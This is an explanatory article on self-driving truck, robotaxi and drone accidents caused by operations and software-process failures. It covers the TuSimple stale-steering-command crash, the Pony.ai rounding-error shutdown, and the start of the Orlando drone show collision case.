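# Accidents in self-driving trucks, robotaxis and drones caused by operations and software process

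## What an operations or software-process failure is, and who reports it

Self-driving trucks, robotaxis (taxis without a driver) and delivery drones travel with no person at the controls. Engineers and regulators use the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task in a road vehicle. Some of that software consists of learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the neural networks that recognise objects. The rest is ordinary code that programmers wrote. People load files onto the vehicles and drones, inspect them, send them out and sometimes help them remotely.

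An operations failure is a failure in how people run the system, including its procedures, staffing, inspections and remote support. For example, a mechanic may skip an inspection. A software-process failure is a failure in how people write, check, release or load ordinary code, settings and updates, such as when an engineer sends the fleet an update that nobody tried on the older vehicles. An accident can also begin with an error by a learned model, which may take a pedestrian for a shadow. All three look alike to a bystander, who sees only that the vehicle hit something.

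### The parts of the machine, in order

A robotaxi approaching a junction first senses its surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) measures shapes and distances, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these roles in the system built by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Drones also use satellite positioning. People have to mount, align and clean all these sensors, and a camera that points slightly off causes errors in every later step.

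Recognition turns the raw sensor readings into a list of objects, such as cyclists and parked vans. Prediction estimates where each of them will be in the next few seconds, and planning then chooses a path and a speed. In almost all systems, learned models do the recognition. They usually do the prediction too, and they are taking over more of the planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle, where the lane past it may be physically clear but turning round may still be the better choice. A third learned component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

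Control software converts the chosen path into steering angle, brake pressure or rotor speed many times a second. It is mostly ordinary code, and the engineering is long established; an aircraft autopilot does much the same work. Some machines have little other software. A drone in a light show, for example, may follow a path from a file without any recognition software, so a learned model could not have caused its accident.

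The vehicle also runs self-checks for problems such as a dead sensor, a lost connection or a command outside the permitted range. A common type is the interlock, which blocks an action until set conditions are met. For example, an interlock can prevent a drone from taking off until the right flight file is on board. When a vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, preferably out of traffic. Engineers have traditionally written such checks as ordinary code, but that is changing too. Waymo uses a separate validation layer, which it describes as "AI-based", to test every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

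The stored files include maps, settings such as the vehicle's weight, and geofences, which are programmed boundaries that a vehicle or aircraft must not cross. People prepare most of these files, but Waymo says an AI-driven system keeps its maps current. It also says its cars use the map as one input alongside their sensors. Updates, often sent by radio, replace files and code across a whole fleet, so a single mistake can reach thousands of vehicles at once.

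People are the last part of operations. Dispatchers decide when a vehicle leaves, and inspectors decide whether it is fit to operate. Some companies still use a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and is expected to take over when the automation fails. Remote workers respond when a vehicle gets stuck.

Companies differ in how much of this is learned. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors rely increasingly on "end-to-end" systems, in which one network takes in raw sensor data and puts out driving commands. Waymo has a commercial interest in that contrast, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the companies' designs more similar than their reputations suggest. If one network does everything, an investigator may be able to establish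 that it misjudged the scene, but not at which step. The files, updates and people remain separate in any design.

### A test of cause

As a working test, an accident counts as an operations or software-process failure if it would still have happened even if the learned model had judged the scene perfectly. Mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, are the exception.

Suppose a technician loads a small delivery van's settings onto a heavy van. The software detects a stopped lorry ahead in good time and correctly predicts that it will not move. The planning code uses the settings to calculate the braking distance and starts braking at that distance from the lorry. The heavy van needs twenty metres more to stop, so it hits the lorry. Better detection or prediction would not have prevented the crash, because both were correct.

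Suppose a robotaxi meets a man carrying a large mirror across the street. The files are current, the sensors are clean and the staff have done everything in the manual. The recognition model mistakes the reflection for open road, and the car does not slow down. Perfect judgement by the model would have prevented the accident, so it is classed as a failure of the learned model.

Many accidents are harder to classify. For example, a city might close a lane on a bridge and notify the robotaxi company, but the notice sits in an inbox for three days and the stored map still shows the lane as open. When a car arrives, its cameras detect a row of low barriers in poor light, but the learned planner gives too much weight to the map and drives through them. A perfect model would have stopped, so under the test this is a model failure. But the accident also wouldn't have happened if the people and the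 ordinary code had done their part, because with a correct map the car would have changed lanes. Either fix would have prevented the accident, so a count that puts it in only one group misstates its cause.

The test tends to attribute crashes to the model, because a model that perceived everything perfectly could notice the results of many botched procedures in time to avoid a crash. It also leaves out the process that allowed a weak model onto the road. If a company does too little testing and releases a model that misreads mirrors, the crash still counts as a model failure, although a stricter release check would have kept the car off the road. Applying the test also requires knowing what the software had recognised in the seconds before impact, and that information is held in the company's logs.

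### Remote assistance and remote driving

The distinction between operations and driving is most likely to be unclear for remote workers. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice over a data link, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. For example, a worker might look through the cameras of a car that has stopped at roadworks and suggest a way round. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person controls steering and speed directly.

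In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether their remote staff only advise vehicles or also drive them. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora that its staff can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer to a request will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply, published together with Interiano's, is similar. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. It had also built a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla's staff may also take direct control as a last resort once the car is at or below 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph.

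Delay matters far more for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its workers in the Philippines, who only advise. At 65 mph a vehicle covers about seven metres in that time. Anyone steering over such a link would see the road as it was seven metres earlier, and their correction would take more time to reach the vehicle. Advice can also become a stale command, an instruction carried out after the situation it was meant for has passed. The companies say the ADS checks each suggestion against its sensor data and can refuse it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions that assurance, citing a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker's wrong answer. It also notes that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

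The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance also matters when deciding what caused an accident. If a remote driver steers into a wall, the accident is an operations failure because the learned model was not driving. If the car follows bad advice from a remote assistant, either the assistant or the model could have prevented the mistake.

### Who writes the record

Most of the public evidence on US road vehicles comes from company reports. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has ordered named makers and operators to report crashes. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies when the automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and a failed attempt to engage the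 system also counts. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies that report late or untruthfully can be fined $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million.

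In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA kept these rules unchanged while it plans to turn them into a permanent regulation. It expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year. The agency turned down requests to collect near misses and mileage. It also declined to require independent verification, saying this would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It said it also reads police reports, press coverage and complaints, and does not rely entirely on what companies file.

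The resulting data are more useful for spotting problems than for explaining them. NHTSA publishes the entries as the companies wrote them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a first report may be incomplete, because a company must file whether or not it has verified the facts and has no duty to investigate further. One crash can produce several reports, and the data don't include mileage, so a large careful fleet can look worse than a small careless one. Companies may also claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative is where a reader would look for a wrong file or a remote worker's mistake, but Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla withheld all of its narratives for a time. Some reports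 may also be late. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) mentions a federal investigation into Tesla's apparent failure to report crashes promptly.

The order does not require crash reports for events without an impact, such as a fleet freezing in traffic without a collision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed one known incident and gave a media report as its source. The investigators thought it highly likely that there had been others. The order also does not cover drones, because they are aircraft.

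A maker that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. For an ADS, the remedy is often a software update, which does not require taking the car to a garage. Because the maker has to name a defect, a recall report can be more informative about faulty code than a crash report. But a badly run control room may not count as a vehicle defect, in which case no recall is required. The filing also does not prove that the remedy works. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 over a problem with school buses, and eleven months later regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

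The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents on the road and in the air, is the main outside author of reports on these failures. It can recommend changes but not order them. Its preliminary reports give early facts but no cause. For example, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) opens with a warning that the information is "preliminary and subject to change". It lists Waymo and the Austin school district as parties to the investigation, which means they take part in the fact-finding. The board's own staff write the analysis, and the final report, often a year or more later, gives the formal finding of probable cause. Companies can ask the NTSB to keep trade secrets out of the public file, but a larger limit is that the board investigates only a few of these accidents.

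Company statements come out sooner, but nobody outside the company has to check them. They can also be selective, as the replies to Markey's letter show. Markey asked for every recorded crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo declined to answer publicly, calling the information confidential. Tesla did not answer the question in its reply, and Interiano responded by repeating that Aurora's staff only advise. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers step in.

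Leaked internal incident reports, emails and videos sometimes supply details missing from public records. Engineers write the reports and emails for colleagues, so they can be blunter about a missed check than anything in a regulator's database, and the company has had no chance to redact embarrassing details. But the leaker chooses what to release, and an internal report may contain an early theory that the engineers later dropped.

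## The TuSimple truck that obeyed an old steering command, 2022

On 6 April 2022, a self-driving truck on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, swerved out of its lane and hit the concrete median barrier, injuring nobody. TuSimple, the San Diego company that ran the truck, reported the crash to NHTSA and blamed human error. The report became public that June as part of data on 130 crashes of automated vehicles since July 2021, only three of which involved trucks, according to The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash* (2022). According to a leaked internal report described that August in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the truck had carried out an instruction two and a half minutes too late.

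TuSimple was a leader in self-driving trucks at the time. In December 2021 one of its trucks drove 80 miles on Arizona highways with nobody in the cab. In March 2022 its founder, Xiaodi Hou, told CNBC that the company had "no unconquered technical challenges on the table".

### The sequence of events

The truck was heading west with a safety driver and a test engineer in the cab. TuSimple's safety framework for driverless runs describes road tests with such a crew as the stage after simulation and track testing (TuSimple, 2021). The automated driving system was off, and the crew tried to turn it back on. According to TuSimple's filing with NHTSA, the computer unit had not initialised, so the system was not functional and the crew should not have tried to activate it.

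The truck turned sharply left anyway. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* describes it crossing the next lane while the driver tried to steer back. Its left front corner hit the concrete barrier. The impact scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit, according to the filing as summarised in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). TuSimple credited the driver with preventing a crash, although the truck had hit the barrier.

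The explanation for the left turn comes from the internal report, which the public knows only through The Wall Street Journal. The filing does not give one. According to the report, someone in the cab engaged the system without properly rebooting it, and the system then executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that it should have erased.

CDLLife (2022) describes a second leak, a video of the swerve that an alleged whistleblower gave to a trucking channel on YouTube. It has one view of the road and one of the driver. In the video, the truck leaves a middle lane, crosses the far left lane and hits the median, narrowly missing a smaller truck on the way. TuSimple did not vouch for the footage but issued a statement about the crash within days of its release.

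The details about the crew, the failed start-up, the driver's takeover and the damage come from TuSimple's own filing, while the age of the command and the failure to erase it come from a leaked document. Hou had a chance to correct the leaked details the day after the newspaper article, when an analyst on TuSimple's earnings call asked whether he wanted to refute anything in it (TuSimple, 2022). Hou spoke of misunderstandings, but the only one he discussed was whether the company had properly reported the crash to the authorities.

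The self-driving features had been off for about 30 seconds before the crash, according to the summary of the filing in KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because a system driving normally until then would have replaced a command from two minutes earlier many times over. The computer may have stopped producing new commands before the features went off, or the old command may have been stored separately. It's also possible that nobody measured the 30 seconds, because NHTSA's reporting rules use a window of exactly that length.

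### How an expiry limit would have stopped it

The Journal's article gives a speed of 65 mph. At that speed, a truck travels about 2.7 miles (4.4 kilometres) in two and a half minutes. Turning left may have made sense 2.7 miles earlier, for a bend or a lane change, but no public document describes what the command was for.

A steering command is normally useful for a small fraction of a second. The controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system, sends a new one every 0.03 seconds, according to Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd*. A truck at 65 mph moves less than a metre in that time. TuSimple's rate is not public, but at Autoware's rate a controller would have sent 5,000 newer commands in two and a half minutes.

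The usual protection is a time stamp with an expiry limit. The program that produces a command attaches the time to it. Just before the steering moves, another program subtracts that time from the current time and discards the command if the difference exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 seconds, which allows for a few late messages. A command stamped 10:00:00.00 that arrives at 10:00:00.03 is 0.03 seconds old, so the program accepts it. At 10:02:30.00 the same command is 150 seconds old, so the program discards it and leaves the steering with the driver.

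Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that the truck should not respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. A control loop running 33 times a second could not meet that limit if each command had to hold until the next one arrived 0.03 seconds later. But even a much looser limit would have rejected TuSimple's command, such as the one second without a command after which Autoware's monitor reports an error.

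Time stamps are reliable only if the clocks agree, and a computer that is still starting up may have the wrong time. It is therefore sensible to also clear old commands at start-up, whatever their stamps. The erasure mentioned in the internal report may have been such a step.

Ordinary robotics software can easily keep a steering command for minutes. ROS 2 is a widely used set of tools through which the programs in a robot exchange messages. Its "lifespan" setting silently drops any message older than a chosen limit, but unless a programmer chooses one, the limit is usually infinite, according to *Quality of Service settings*. Another setting keeps the last messages and delivers them to programs that start late. This is helpful for a map, which is still correct ten minutes later, but dangerous for a steering command. According to the same documentation, a service that restarts may receive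 outdated requests if its programmers choose the wrong setting.

Autoware's default configuration stores the latest steering command for programs that start late and ask for it. It relies on other checks for safety, including an emergency stop if commands arrive too rarely. It is unknown whether TuSimple's software worked in a similar way. The comparison shows only that command expiry is a standard feature that someone has to turn on.

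### Was it human error?

TuSimple blamed human error all summer. The filing described "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error". In a statement of 26 July, quoted by CDLLife, the company said that two operators had re-engaged the system without completing all the necessary steps. Hou repeated this to analysts a week later, but he also called the crash a "correctable flaw" and took responsibility as chief executive, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*.

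There is a reasonable case for the company's view. By every account the crew skipped a step, and the truck would otherwise have stayed in its lane. The truck was a prototype, and part of a test crew's job is to follow the procedures that make an unfinished system safe to test. The driver was also there to catch mistakes, and probably prevented a worse collision.

The company's own filing weakens that case. TuSimple wrote that the system was not functional and that the attempt to engage it had failed. A failed attempt should leave the driver steering. But if the internal report is right, enough of the system was working to turn the wheel and send the truck into the barrier, even though the truck did not begin driving itself properly.

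The Carnegie Mellon researchers said it was misleading to blame the accident entirely on human error. They told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash, and gave three examples. As far as the article shows, they worked from the company's disclosures and not its code, so each safeguard is worth checking against the reported facts.

The simplest safeguard is an interlock that prevents anyone from engaging a system that is not working properly. Autoware's *Control component design* includes a program that checks whether switching to automated driving is safe before requesting control of the vehicle. With a sound check of this kind, the system would not have engaged when the crew mistakenly pressed the button. An expiry limit would also have been enough by itself despite the crew's mistake, as the arithmetic above shows.

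The researchers also said that the system should never allow so sharp a turn at 65 mph. This is good practice too. According to Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, the last program in Autoware's chain limits steering based on speed, with separate limits for the moment of switching to automated driving. The limit depends on speed because sideways acceleration equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the turn. With an illustrative limit of 3 metres per second squared, a truck with six metres between its axles could turn its front wheels by about 22 degrees at 15 mph, enough for a street corner, but by little more than one degree at 65 mph.

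But a limit on sharp turns might not have prevented this crash. At a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a truck still moves the width of a highway lane in about 1.6 seconds. The swerve would have been gentler, and the driver would have had slightly more time to correct it. Whether that would have kept the truck off the barrier depends on how quickly the driver reacted and how sharp the real turn was, and neither figure is public.

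The two explanations also have different implications for TuSimple's other trucks. If the cause was one crew's lapse, retraining that crew would have fixed most of the problem. But if the software could run an old command whenever someone skipped a step, any truck with the same software could do it again, and the command might be a right turn or hard braking next to another car. TuSimple treated the problem as general, grounding its entire fleet and upgrading all of its systems.

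TuSimple also defended itself by saying that human error causes 94% of all accidents, a figure from NHTSA. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the agency, objects to this use of the figure in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. NHTSA had described the driver's error as the last event in the chain leading to a crash and warned against reading it as the cause. Cummings lists the TuSimple crash among those in which "faulty software was to blame", and argues that automation moves human error from driving to writing code.

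The company added that this was the first road incident it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing, whereas large trucks in the United States have more than 500,000 crashes a year. This comparison is weak because TuSimple did not say how many miles the national fleet drove, and its own trucks had a human ready to take over for nearly all of their test miles.

The evidence therefore suggests that the software and the safety driver both helped cause the accident, with the software contributing more. By March 2023, TuSimple had acknowledged that both were responsible, FreightWaves reported.

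If the leaked account is accurate, the crash is also an unusually clear case under the test of cause set out earlier. The truck acted on an old steering command that had nothing to do with the road in front of it, so a model that judged the scene perfectly would have made no difference. The skipped step was an operations failure, and the missing checks were a software-process failure. On the known facts, the fault could have occurred in a machine with no learned model, although Cummings presents the crash as a lesson about AI.

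Some former employees described the crash as part of a wider pattern. According to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel did not always switch off the automated system, and managers had dismissed the complaints. If that happened on Interstate 10, the driver would have had to overcome the software's steering while correcting the truck's turn, but no public account confirms or rules this out. John Lindland, a former head of safety, had sued in 2021, claiming that TuSimple fired him for refusing to sign off on safety standards it had not met. The company denied this and said it actively sought out its employees' concerns. These allegations make it more plausible that hurried engineering may have contributed to the missing checks, but they don't explain how the old command remained in the system.

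### The fix and the federal inquiries

TuSimple changed its software so that nobody could engage the automated system unless the computer was fully functional. The researchers had said this interlock was missing, and a former TuSimple engineer told The Wall Street Journal that it was long overdue. Hou told analysts that the company had also overhauled the crew's controls for the system, so that a human error would not cause a machine error, and had tightened its training. TuSimple described these measures as protection against human error, although the main one was a software change. It did not say, in its statement or on the call, whether it had also put an age limit on commands.

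The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, had opened a "safety compliance investigation" and mentioned the crash in a letter to the company dated 26 May 2022. Officials from FMCSA and NHTSA visited TuSimple's site in Tucson. In August, Hou said neither agency had asked for changes.

TuSimple (2023) announced on 2 March that FMCSA had closed its investigation without penalties, and that NHTSA had never opened one. The Journal had reported the previous summer that NHTSA was joining the inquiry, so NHTSA's role may have been limited to questions and the site visit. The announcement mentioned no official finding about the cause. Compliance investigators check whether a company has followed the rules, and a company can follow all of them while running software that accepts old commands.

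The crash brought TuSimple months of bad publicity, and a boardroom fight later that year did further damage. By March 2023 a new chief executive had shut down the fleet of freight trucks with safety drivers, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple needs to win markets, customers as it stabilizes*.

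## The Pony.ai car shut down by a rounding error, 2021

On 28 October 2021, a driverless test car owned by Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer that tests in China and California, hit a street sign on a median in Fremont, California. According to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a self-check had raised a false alarm about the car's position and shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving. The check caused this crash, whereas TuSimple's truck crashed five months later partly because it lacked checks that would have blocked a bad command.

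### The crash

The car was a Hyundai Kona, one of ten that Pony.ai had registered for testing without a safety driver. The crash happened at 10:50 a.m., according to a trade press article in the AI Incident Database. In its *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Pony.ai wrote that the car turned right from Cushing Parkway onto Fremont Boulevard and began changing lanes to the left. During the lane change, the car hit the centre divider and the traffic sign on it, moderately damaging its front and undercarriage. It injured nobody and hit no other vehicle.

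That description does not mention a shutdown, and a reader would probably conclude that the software had failed to see the divider or misjudged the lane change. But Pony.ai's later chronology shows that its engineers corrected the code on the evening of the crash, so the company presumably knew the cause when it described the accident to the state.

The recall report includes the missing step but omits the lane change. According to the report, a routine check of the car's position ran during the test drive, treated a tiny rounding difference as a mismatch in location and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign.

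The lane change probably explains why such a short time was enough. Neither document gives the car's speed, but at 30 mph a car travels about 33 metres in two and a half seconds. If it is pointing three degrees to the left of the road when the software stops steering, it drifts about 1.75 metres sideways over that distance, or half the width of a lane.

No safety driver was in the car to correct it. NHTSA (2022), in a document opening an inquiry into Pony.ai's crash reports, described the car as "operating in driverless autonomous mode". Hope (2022), in *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*, wrote that the company was testing the car without a human safety operator.

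If Pony.ai's account is right, this was a software-process failure by the same test of cause used for the TuSimple crash. The error was in ordinary code, and a learned model with perfect judgement could not have helped once the system running it had shut down. The account comes entirely from the company, although NHTSA had asked it to file the report and had made its own inquiries first.

### How rounding raises a false alarm

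Computers usually store numbers that are not whole in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Similarly, a pocket calculator with four decimal places stores one third as 0.3333, and multiplying that by three gives 0.9999 instead of 1. Computers count in binary, where even one tenth has endless digits, so they have to round it too.

Suppose one program in a car places the car 0.3 kilometres past a junction. A second program calculates the same position by adding distances of 0.1 and 0.2 kilometres. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, it gets 0.30000000000000004. The two results differ by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, but a check that requires exact equality will report a mismatch.

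The standard remedy is to set a tolerance, so that the check raises an alarm only if the two positions differ by more than a chosen limit. The table compares the two methods, using a limit of 10 centimetres.

| First program (km) | Second program (km) | True difference | Exact comparison | Comparison with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.3 | None | Match | Match |
| 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.2 | None | Mismatch (false alarm) | Match |
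| 0.3 | 0.302 | 2 metres | Mismatch | Mismatch |

Testing can miss such a bug. In the first row, the rounding errors in 0.2 and 0.3 happen to cancel, so the exact comparison gives the right answer. A programmer who tried only that case would think the check worked.

Pony.ai has not published the code, and its bug may have been subtler than a plain test for equality. Exact comparisons of separately calculated positions tend to fail often, but the company blamed a "very rare combination of factors". The check may have compared map sections instead of distances. Suppose a map is divided into 100-metre sections, and each program finds the car's section by dividing its position in kilometres by 0.1 and dropping the fraction. For a car at 0.3 kilometres, the first program gets 2.9999999999999996 and chooses section 2, while the second gets slightly more than 3 and chooses section 3. The check then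 fails, even though the two positions differ by less than the width of an atom. This can happen only when the car is almost exactly on a boundary as the check runs, so months of driving might pass without an alarm.

A tolerance has to be larger than the rounding errors and smaller than any error that would matter on the road. This is easy with 64-bit numbers, because 10 centimetres is more than a trillion times the difference in the example, but it can be hard with the shorter 32-bit format. Fremont is about 4,150 kilometres north of the equator, and a 32-bit number can store that distance in metres only in steps of 25 centimetres. A tolerance of 10 centimetres would then cause false alarms. Pony.ai did not say which format it used, but it called the differences "operationally immaterial".

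False alarms also become more frequent as engineers add checks. If a car runs 200 independent checks and each gives a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, the car will have one about every 500 hours. Engineers can reduce the rate by requiring several bad readings in a row before the software acts, but the software then responds more slowly to real faults. At 30 mph, a car travels another four metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. Since no check is perfect, the car's response also has to be safe when the alarm is false.

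### Why switching off was not safe

Cutting the power is often safe for a stationary machine, such as a factory robot. But a moving car keeps rolling, and shutting down its driving software takes away the steering and braking it needs to stop safely.

Shutting down makes more sense with a safety driver in the seat, because the driver can take over. Pony.ai also tested cars with safety drivers in California, so it may have designed the shutdown for those cars and kept it in the driverless ones. The recall report does not cover this. Even an alert driver would have had less than two and a half seconds to notice the shutdown and steer away from the median.

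In 4brad's *3 At-fault accidents involving Robocars and what they mean*, written before the cause became public, Brad Templeton questioned the value of testing with neither a safety driver nor passengers, arguing that companies could easily afford the driver and that such tests taught them little about the driving system. The Fremont crash is a partial exception, because it exposed a dangerous response that a quick safety driver might have hidden. But Pony.ai could have learned the same thing on a closed track.

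A moving car that cannot continue should instead reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. How it does this depends on what still works, according to J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). The Stanford article proposes a separate term, "attainable" minimal risk condition, for the state a vehicle can still reach given its limitations at the time.

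In Fremont, the car could probably have stopped safely in its lane. The recall report mentions no fault in the sensors, brakes or steering. The software had only wrongly flagged the car's position on the map as unreliable. A car does not need that position to stop in its lane, because its sensors can measure the distance to the divider directly.

A controlled stop would have required a second program that kept running after the main system shut down, with its own access to the brakes and preferably the steering. The stop would also have required a plan prepared in advance, because the main system could no longer make one. In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues built a prototype that can stop a car even after all its electronics have failed.

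While the car is driving normally, a planning unit repeatedly calculates how hard it should brake if everything failed within the next quarter of a second, and sets a hydraulic valve to match. The electronics also send a steady "watchdog" signal, which holds back a store of hydraulic pressure. If the signal stops, the pressure flows through the valve to the brakes without any computer having to act. The design assumes the steering wheel is lightly locked in its current position, so the planner can predict the car's path. The planning took about 30 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The team tested the prototype on closed roads and in simulated traffic.

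The planner is needed because braking as hard as possible can be dangerous. Beyerer and colleagues warn that it can cause a rear-end collision, make the tyres slide or leave the car stopped on a railway crossing. They think full braking is usually the safest choice at low speed on dry city streets.

Full braking might have prevented the collision in Fremont. On a dry road, a car travelling at 30 mph can stop in about 13 metres. If Pony.ai's car was moving at that speed and coasted for nearly two and a half seconds, the sign was more than 30 metres away when the system shut down, and immediate braking would have stopped the car in time. If it coasted for only half a second, the sign was about seven metres away, and braking would only have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. The recall report is consistent with both cases and does not record whether the car braked.

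Steering could have helped even in the second case. Beyerer and colleagues mention an earlier design for a car whose recognition and planning have failed but whose basic electronics still work. The design uses predictions made before the failure to steer the car to a safe place, usually the side of the road. That kind of failure is closer to what happened in Fremont than a total loss of power is.

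Pony.ai could have discovered the problem without first finding the rounding bug. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommend fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and observe the result. If a tester had forced the position check to fail during a lane change on a track, the car would have coasted off course, regardless of what triggered the alarm. Koopman and Wagner also recommend keeping simple safety functions separate from the most complex driving software, which would make it easier to keep a basic stopping program running.

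A controlled stop has its own risks, and whole fleets of robotaxis have since stopped in traffic. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) accept that slowing or stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but argue that the industry needs to rethink its reliance on it. The car in Fremont, however, did not make a controlled stop.

### The recall and the permit

On 24 February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the driving system had a safety defect and asked for a recall report. The company filed one on 3 March. The agency called it the "first recall of an automated driving system", according to Reuters' *Startup Pony.ai agrees to automated driving software recall* (2022).

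Recall 22E-016 covered three vehicles. The bug affected software versions v2_20210712 through v2_20210920_RC38, and v2_20211004. Pony.ai gave production dates from 9 July to 28 October 2021, so the bug remained in several releases over nearly 16 weeks.

Hope reported that the crash was understood to be the first involving a Pony.ai autonomous vehicle in millions of miles of testing. That record is weak evidence of how rare the false alarm was, because only three vehicles had the affected software and they had used it for less than four months. If a false alarm occurred in a car with a safety driver, the driver could also have taken over and prevented a crash.

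Engineers rewrote the faulty lines on the evening of the crash so that the check would interpret rounding differences correctly, and they updated all the affected vehicles the next day, long before the recall. The recall report identifies the danger as a shutdown while the car is moving, but the only remedy it describes removes one cause of such a shutdown. It mentions no change to what the car does after a shutdown, so another false alarm, or a real fault, could have had the same result. Pony.ai may have fixed this separately, since it told Reuters that it had suspended testing for a thorough review.

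Pony.ai also objected that its system had never entered interstate commerce, because the cars were not for sale and had never left California. NHTSA disagreed in *Software Error May Cause ADS Shutdown* (2022), noting that the company used the cars on public roads, and wrote that the objection did not affect Pony.ai's legal obligations.

Pony.ai submitted its first report to NHTSA on 12 November 2021, fifteen days after the crash, and three more by 15 December. On 24 March 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the reports were timely and accurate. It closed the inquiry in January 2025.

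California's DMV had already suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing on 19 November 2021, six months after granting it. It was the first time the state had suspended such a permit. The DMV did not publicly explain which aspect of the crash had led to its decision, according to the South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*. Hope reported in March 2022 that the company would get the permit back once the DMV had verified the repair.

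The suspension did not affect Pony.ai's permit for testing with safety drivers, but the company lost that permit too in May 2022. UPI (2022) reported that the DMV had found numerous violations on the drivers' records and concluded that Pony.ai had failed to monitor them.

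## The Orlando drone show launched without its final flight paths, 2024

On 21 December 2024, drones in a holiday light show collided above Lake Eola Park in Orlando, Florida. One of them struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). In January 2025, the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* stated that the drones had taken off without the file containing their final flight paths. Local news outlets reported in September 2026 that the board's final findings name a different mistake as the probable cause. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the pilot had failed to centre the show over the spot where the drones stood.

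By either account, the drones flew on wrong or incomplete data that people had given them, and no learned model made an error. The accident was therefore an operations failure, possibly combined with a software-process failure. The status lights in Orlando were green although the data was wrong, the reverse of the Pony.ai case, in which a self-check raised an alarm over correct data.

### The last minutes before the launch

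Sky Elements, a drone-show company from Texas, laid out 500 drones in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake's north-east corner. Each was a Uvify IFO, a four-propeller drone about 27 centimetres across and weighing about a kilogram. The pilot told the NTSB that the day's set-up was standard and included preflight checks and making sure that all the show computers had the same, current programming.

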